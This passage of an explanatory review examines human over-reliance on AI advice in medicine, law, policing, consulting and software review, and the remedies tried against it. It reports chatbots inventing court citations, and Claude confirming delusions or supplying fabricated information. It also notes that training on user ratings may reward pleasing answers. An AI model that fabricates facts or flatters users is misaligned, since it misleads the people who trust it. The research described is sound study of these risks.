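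Here A is the share of all cases in which the doctor starts out wrong and the software is right, B is the share in which the doctor starts out right and the software is wrong, U is the under-reliance rate and O is the over-reliance rate. In this study A was 23% and B was 6.5%, which predicts a gain in accuracy of about 12.6 percentage points. The actual gain was 11.8 points, from 70.8% to 82.6%, because in six cases doctors abandoned a right answer even though the software agreed with it. If the software had been so much worse that B was more than about 1.8 times A, the same reliance rates would have made the doctors less accurate overall.

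Those six cases also show that people change their minds for reasons other than advice. A full test needs a group that reconsiders its answers without AI, which this study lacked. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* also lacked such a group. Its trainee radiologists changed their classification of a mammogram in 9.7% of readings after seeing the software's output, and changed their confidence in 19.2%. Asking for an answer before showing the output may also affect the result, since people can become attached to an answer they have written down. Clinical software usually shows its output straight away, so these designs may understate over-reliance in practice.

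### False prompts and missed findings

Wrong advice can cause two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on an incorrect suggestion, such as ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it. An error of omission is overlooking a problem that the software failed to flag. Omissions are harder to study because the clinician has no suggestion to accept or reject, so researchers have to compare clinicians who use the software with those who don't.

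In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues in London tested an older generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammography films. When the software left a cancer unmarked, readers who used it were less likely to spot the cancer than readers working without it, probably because an unmarked film seemed safe.

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82% to about 46%. The readers didn't first grade the mammograms on their own, so it is unclear how many of the errors they would have made anyway.

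Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested false AI prompts on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the prompts. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Only nine readers took part, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference between the groups.

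### Trained doctors with a faulty chatbot

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. These physicians should have been unusually well prepared, because they had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary medical resources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

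The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive the chatbot's unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

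In Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. The scoring plan gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final choice, and sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% range) |
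|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Only half the cases contained errors, so the average understates the effect on those cases. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, scores on the flawed ones fell by about 28 points. If the doctors who never consulted the chatbot lost nothing, those who did lost about 40 points. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that doctors were still quite vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial did not record what each doctor thought before reading the advice, so these figures are not over-reliance rates.

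Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, replied that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A doctor who reads a misleading referral letter may do just as badly. On this view, the trial confirmed what psychologists already knew, that wrong information misleads people, but did not show that doctors are especially prone to following wrong advice from AI.

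Qazi and colleagues couldn't answer this objection with their two groups, because everyone had access to the chatbot. Answering it would require a third group that received the same mistaken text, attributed to a colleague. If that group did as badly as the group with the faulty chatbot, the error would explain the harm, not the fact that it came from a chatbot. A fourth group with no advice would test whether doctors did better with the tool than without it. Rodman and Zwaan asked for this last comparison in a 2026 article that *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises.

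In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either AI or a human. The physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice under either label, and those with less expertise in the task were more likely to agree with it. A follow-up using only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians were somewhat more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, so the source may matter a little.

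The objection seems right about the psychology, but it doesn't reduce the danger. A hospital that installs a chatbot adds a new source of wrong advice, and many doctors may receive the same mistake. The trial doesn't show whether a hospital should install one, because the doctors received wrong advice in half their cases, far more often than they would from a useful tool. If the software were wrong in 5% of cases and each error lowered scores by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points, which the benefit of its correct answers could easily outweigh. However, doctors who rarely see an error may check less carefully, so each error could lower scores by more.

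### Explanations and citations

A common proposal for helping people detect errors is to have the software give its reasons. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the public and on doctors. The 623 lay participants each tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and a confidence figure, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

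| Lay participants' change in accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Because it was right about five photographs in six, explanations still produced an average gain of about 7.7 points (5/6 × 13.4 − 1/6 × 21.1), compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. By the same arithmetic, adding an explanation raises average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and wrongly dismissing a melanoma is much more harmful than worrying about a harmless mole.

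The explanations rarely invented features and more often applied vague criteria, such as an irregular border, to features that were only partly present. Doctors could check the explanations against what they knew of the disease, but lay people had little knowledge to draw on. Participants also trusted poor explanations of correct predictions more than they trusted poor heat maps or poorly matched images.

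Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. The AI's prediction alone raised the share whose first diagnosis was right by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7 points, though the difference between these gains could be due to chance. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, and MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* concludes that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians.

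That conclusion may be too generous. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who would have been wrong anyway can accept a different wrong diagnosis from the AI without affecting the score. A comparison with 320 medical students is more persuasive, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says more cautiously that the effect shrinks sharply with clinical training but does not disappear.

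Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points when they saw the AI's answer first. For the public, the rise averaged 8.4 points across all types of explanation and could have been due to chance. Doctors' apparent resistance to wrong AI advice may therefore depend partly on having formed an opinion beforehand.

In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors judged whether each cited passage supported the software's answer. When the software was wrong and the doctors had the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported the software, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. None of those passages could really have supported a wrong answer, though many were about the relevant disease or drug. The experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed the doctors'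 minds, since a doctor already half persuaded by the answer may read the citations more favourably. Still, a citation can help a doctor check an answer only if the doctor can tell a passage that supports it from one that is merely about the same subject.

### Doctors who see the evidence for themselves

In most of these studies, doctors don't learn how the case turned out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would stop trusting a wrong classification if they saw how patients fared. Doctors recruited online each saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to an invented treatment and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

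The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the treatment. At the end, the doctors rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct value |
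|---|---|---|---|
| Effective treatment: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective treatment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless treatment: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless treatment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

Following the label also limited what the doctors could learn. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. The doctors could still compare recoveries among treated patients, about 27 in that group and 17 in the other, and the recovery rate was the same in both. Most doctors didn't use this comparison to correct the label.

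The AI can account for only part of the doctors' error in the second experiment. Even for patients with the less favourable label, the doctors rated a useless treatment at 47 out of 100. People commonly credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway. The label caused the difference of about 20 points between the groups.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here too. In an earlier study from 2025, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern among ordinary internet users with a classification that they did not present as AI, so any authoritative label might have this effect. Vinas and her co-authors also accept that the doctors' deference could have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and medical training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. In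 a real clinic, they would have the patient's history and their own knowledge of the disease. But the experiment is worrying for new treatments, where doctors have little prior knowledge and would have to notice the AI's errors from the results of treatment.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Checking the software requires a doctor who could do the task without it. In colonoscopy, software marks possible growths on a live video of the bowel. The main measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Randomised trials found that the software raises this rate while it is running. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one of these trials.

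In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced the software. The share of these examinations in which doctors found growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. One explanation is that doctors had become used to waiting for the software to mark the screen and searched less actively on their own.

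A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations, such as a heavier workload or a change in the patients. The study covered only a few months in each period and included only experienced doctors, so it provides no evidence about trainees or whether the skill returns. Sánchez considers this evidence, like the mammography experiments, a signal that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

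| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before, though three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish study, the results are compatible with anything from a modest gain to a fall to about 23%. A decline as large as the Polish one lies just outside that range. But the software had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have depended on it. Taking both studies together, deskilling remains possible but unproven, and it may depend on how much a doctor relied on the tool.

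### From written cases to real patients

Most of this evidence comes from written cases, single images or invented patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study that used acted consultations, notes that most randomised trials of chatbots as diagnostic aids tested doctors on fixed text. A written case already contains the relevant facts. In a clinic, doctors have to find those facts, but they can also examine the patient again if the advice looks odd, which probably makes errors easier to catch. But study participants know they are being tested, and they aren't dealing with a full waiting room or the end of a night shift.

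Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measuring trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fails to show when a tool is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might reject a suggested diagnosis but order a useful test because of it. Researchers who recorded only the diagnosis would count the advice as ignored.

Older evidence suggests that clinicians follow wrong computer advice in practice as well as in the laboratory. Machines that record the heart's electrical activity have printed automatic interpretations for decades. *Black Box Warning*, a review of chatbots in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of recordings that the computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. That over-reliance rate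 is not far below the 35% that Chanda and colleagues measured, although the two studies counted different things.

Recent trials with real patients are more encouraging, but they measure over-reliance only indirectly. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds in the AI group, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, whereas more would be expected if radiologists had paid less attention wherever the software marked nothing. Screening correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers that the software missed, because the additional cancers it found could have offset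 them.

Field data on chatbots are scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but much weaker evidence about rare errors, because a doctor who accepted one wrong suggestion in every 50 consultations would leave notes almost the same as anyone else's.

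A hospital could measure its over-reliance rate by recording the doctor's opinion before the software displays its own, then comparing both with the eventual diagnosis. For many conditions, though, nobody independently establishes the right diagnosis. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from the software and the patient recovers anyway, the case will be recorded as a success.

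## Over-reliance in courts, policing and office work

Doctors may follow wrong advice partly because they often have no quick way to check it. A lawyer, by contrast, can look up a court decision in a few minutes, and a detective can ask where a suspect was on the day of the crime. Both also have a duty to check. If over-reliance came mainly from the difficulty of checking, it should be rare in their work.

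### Invented citations in court

A citation to a US court decision gives, in a fixed order, the names of the two sides, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page number, the court and the year. A language model writes a citation like any other text, by predicting one token after another. The training text repeats the citation of a famous case so often that the correct numbers are the most probable. But if the user asks about an obscure legal point, the relevant case may appear only once in the training text, or may not exist. The model can still produce names and numbers in the right form, because nothing in the process requires them to belong to a real decision. If the user asks for the decision itself, the model can make that up too, in a judge's style. Such inventions are usually called hallucinations.

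Some legal research tools search a database of real law before they answer. This helps, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those rates include answers that described real decisions wrongly.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. A passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and his lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that the case was real. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

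Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. It listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The legal-technology company Vaquill (2026) reported that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on October 10 came from the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A separate tracker for Britain lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

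Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, who may have neither legal training nor a subscription to a legal database. They resemble the people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms more than they resemble doctors. But the database also includes many lawyers, and courts have begun to punish them more heavily:

- An Ontario lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator. An expert told Law Times, for *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), that this was the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.
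- A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, after finding fictitious citations in three filings (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).
- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar (Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

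Some lawyers failed to check their citations even after someone had pointed out fake ones. In June 2026 Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them.

Judges have made the same mistake. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce order that relied on two apparently non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it. That summer two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told a US senator that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both drafts were issued before the usual checks.

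The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better models, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". The latest figures will probably rise, though. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and late November, and only 117 cases are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new ones must belong to earlier quarters.

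The count also isn't measured against the number of filings written with AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus some judges' decisions in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The total therefore depends on how many filings people write with AI, how many of those contain an invention, and how often a court notices and mentions it. AI use has probably grown. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If so, the falling count suggests that a smaller share of AI-assisted filings contain inventions, unless courts have started to overlook them.

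Courts may be missing citations to real cases that don't support the argument. These are harder to catch than invented cases, because someone has to read the case rather than just search for it. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained of invented quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

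### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police use facial-recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs. The software lists the most similar faces. A large database usually contains some innocent lookalikes, and if the culprit isn't in it, every match is wrong. If the software wrongly matches one in a million photographs of other people, a search of 10 million such photographs will produce ten false matches on average.

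A match can therefore suggest whom to investigate, but it can't establish guilt, and police have been told this in writing for years. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020 was the first widely reported wrongful arrest based on such a match. The report that accompanied the match stated in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

As of June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida had counted 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match. One of them, Robert Dillon, is suing police in Florida. He alleges that they used an incorrect match to obtain a warrant while concealing evidence that he could not have committed the crime.

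Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, spent about six months in custody over a series of bank thefts around Fargo, North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her complaint, which gives her account of the case. A woman had used a fake identity card in the thefts. An investigator in a neighbouring town ran the picture through facial-recognition software, which identified Lipps's social media photo as a potential lead, and a Fargo detective then asked for a warrant. The complaint says that Lipps had never been to North Dakota and differed from the woman on the surveillance video in build, facial features and tattoos. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee, but by then she had lost her home and her car.

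Part of that time in custody was for alleged probation violations in Tennessee, and no court has yet tested her account. But the photograph was weak evidence regardless, because a fake identity card may not show the person carrying it. Even a correct match would not have proved who the thief was.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match, although his complaint says department policy treated matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, ruling that an uncorroborated conclusion by AI can't justify an arrest (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)).

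The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that police in many places, not just these three departments, had ignored such standards. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the investigation, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people with no evidence other than the software's identification. In most cases officers had not gathered basic information such as alibis, and they had ignored contradictory evidence, even DNA.

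Some officers try to confirm a facial recognition match by putting the person's photograph in a line-up and asking a witness to pick out the culprit. This can't confirm the match, because the software chose that person for looking like the culprit and the witness is likely to choose them for the same reason. In a brief on the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in 2023 while she was eight months pregnant, the ACLU (2024) rightly argued that an identification based solely on such a search is inherently suggestive. An alibi or a phone record would be independent evidence.

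The fifteen known wrongful arrests aren't enough to calculate an error rate either. The Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations that used the software, but Biometric Update notes that police routinely failed to tell defendants about it. Someone who doesn't know that a match led to their arrest can't challenge the match, and would not appear in the ACLU's count.

### Consultants and puzzle solvers

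Experiments can measure how often reliance on AI leads to errors because they can record total use, which court records and lawsuits do not. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. On product-development tasks that suited the model, those using GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher.

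The researchers designed another task that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. Consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to develop, using a spreadsheet whose figures were misleading unless they also read the interview notes carefully. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. Graders still tended to prefer the AI users' written recommendations, even when they were wrong. Current models would probably solve this case, but they have limits too, and the consultants had little warning that the task was beyond GPT-4's.

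Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 359 people in a laboratory each answered seven such questions. Two thirds of them could consult the chatbot GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

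People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with access to it scored 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on about half the questions, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

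As in the studies of doctors, the 80% includes cases in which people would have been wrong anyway. A rough correction assumes that people who didn't consult the chatbot scored the usual 45.8%, which would mean that those who did scored about 19% when it was wrong. The chatbot would then have misled about 59% of the people who would otherwise have been right, compared with the 35% Chanda and colleagues measured among doctors. The true figure may be lower, since people who enjoyed effortful thinking used the chatbot less, and those who consulted it may already have been weaker at puzzles.

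Average accuracy still rose to about 51% among people with access to the chatbot, even though it was wrong about half the time. Following it was reasonable for someone who found the puzzles hard. More worryingly, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. The third paid some participants for right answers and told them immediately whether each answer was correct. The table covers people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

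| Condition | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per question | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No payment or feedback | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Payment and feedback | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong advice 72% of the time with a time limit and 75% without one. Time pressure mainly hurt those who rejected the advice, because they had less time to work out the right answer themselves. Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, but people still followed most of them.

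The experiments measured whether people adopted an answer, not whether they scrutinised it. Some may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. The participants also had no professional duty and little to lose. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

### Asking a chatbot what to do

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, examined ordinary use in 1.5 million conversations on the company's chat service during one week in December 2025. One Claude model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or hand over a decision that depended on their own values.

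Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, such as Claude confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's messages word for word. Some later regretted it, writing that "it wasn't me".

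These rates measure the potential for harm. A message that Claude drafts may express what the user wanted to say, and the researchers could seldom see what happened afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that users had acted on or become invested in a distorted belief. That figure is probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report a mistake. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale, but one level can separate a mild case from a moderate one.

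Users gave more favourable ratings than usual to the conversations that the study flagged as moderate or severe. Opposing counsel may catch an invented case in a lawyer's filing, but advice on whether to leave a partner can't be checked in the same way. Someone who likes the answer has little reason to question it, and a developer that trains its models on such ratings may encourage the problem.

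### Programmers who review less

The best evidence that people can rely heavily on AI without obvious harm comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The study examined 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026 AI had written about 90% of them.

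| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output doubled, but only about a 1.5-fold increase could be attributed to each developer's own AI use, based on comparisons with colleagues who were not using AI in the same month. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one did not rise. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature.

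The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the company's total output roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Reviewers handled the extra work mainly by approving changes without comment, and AI tools did much of the remaining review.

This division of labour may be sensible if AI-written code is usually sound and automated tests catch many of the errors, because people can then spend their time on the few changes that need thought. But the evidence covers only problems that someone noticed soon enough to fix or reverse. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. Less review could even lower the number of reversals, because fewer people would be looking for problems.

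Code review has also declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by about eight percentage points. By June 2026, comments per line had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. The fall for other changes suggests that reviewers are short of time in general, though some of those changes probably involved AI that the researchers couldn't detect. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most changes written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review.

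### Why people skip a cheap check

A check that takes five minutes can still look like a waste of time. To the person doing it, checking seems worthwhile if

e × d × L > c

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the user's own loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes five minutes to look up, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking costs $500. If one brief in 100 contains an invented case and looking it up always exposes it, checking pays only if the lawyer would lose more than $50,000 by filing it. That is more than any of the penalties given above, so a lawyer who thinks only of the fine may decide not to bother. The calculation changes if they also count their reputation, their licence and the client's case.

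Detectives have usually lost little from a wrongful arrest, since the person in jail bears most of the harm. That may explain the arrests better than haste does. Lipps spent months in custody while her bank held records that could have cleared her.

Fluent output leads people to underestimate e. An invented citation has the same form as a real one, and the consultants' wrong recommendations were better written than their colleagues' correct ones. A heavy workload raises c because checking takes time from other work, as the programmers' reviewers found.

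Better models also reduce e, which gives users less reason to check. If only one brief in 1,000 contained an invented case, checking would seem worthwhile to the lawyer in the example only if they feared losing at least $500,000. There would be far fewer errors, but each would be more likely to reach the judge.

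## What reduces over-reliance, and when deferring is right

A useful remedy for over-reliance makes people reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting many more of the right ones. Researchers call this appropriate reliance, and few remedies have clearly achieved it.

### Training and warnings

A hospital or law firm can start with training because it requires no change to the software, but training doesn't seem to be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still scored 14 points lower when the chatbot's advice contained errors. The Boston consultants given a short introduction to GPT-4 did worse on the misleading task than those who used it without one.

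In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Their accuracy rose, so the lecture did not make them reject all good advice. But every student heard the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether it helped them resist bad advice.

A warning next to the answer is even easier to add. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers on 52 people, most of them young, highly educated and comfortable with technology, and found the disclaimers ineffective even with this group. The study relied on people's own ratings of their trust and did not check whether they had read the disclaimer, so they may have overlooked it, or read it and carried on as before.

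The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a larger experiment that tested three remedies on 400 participants. They solved logic problems from the US law school admission test and estimated quantities from images, with advice from a language model. The remedies were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, probably because people also rejected more correct advice. In some conditions, participants became more confident after misjudging whether to follow the advice.

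This result makes sense for the disclaimer, which is the same for every answer and so can't help people tell which ones to doubt. Expressions of uncertainty that vary from answer to answer could work better. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

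How much good advice people lose this way depends on which answers the software expresses doubt about. Suppose it gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 20. If those 20 include all ten errors, a user who checks only them will see every error. If the 20 are random, the same user will see about two errors and waste time checking about 18 correct answers.

### Explanations that make checking easier

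Written explanations made lay people follow the AI more often in the skin cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues, whether or not it was right. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) also finds in earlier research that explanations alone don't reduce over-reliance and can increase it by making people trust the software more.

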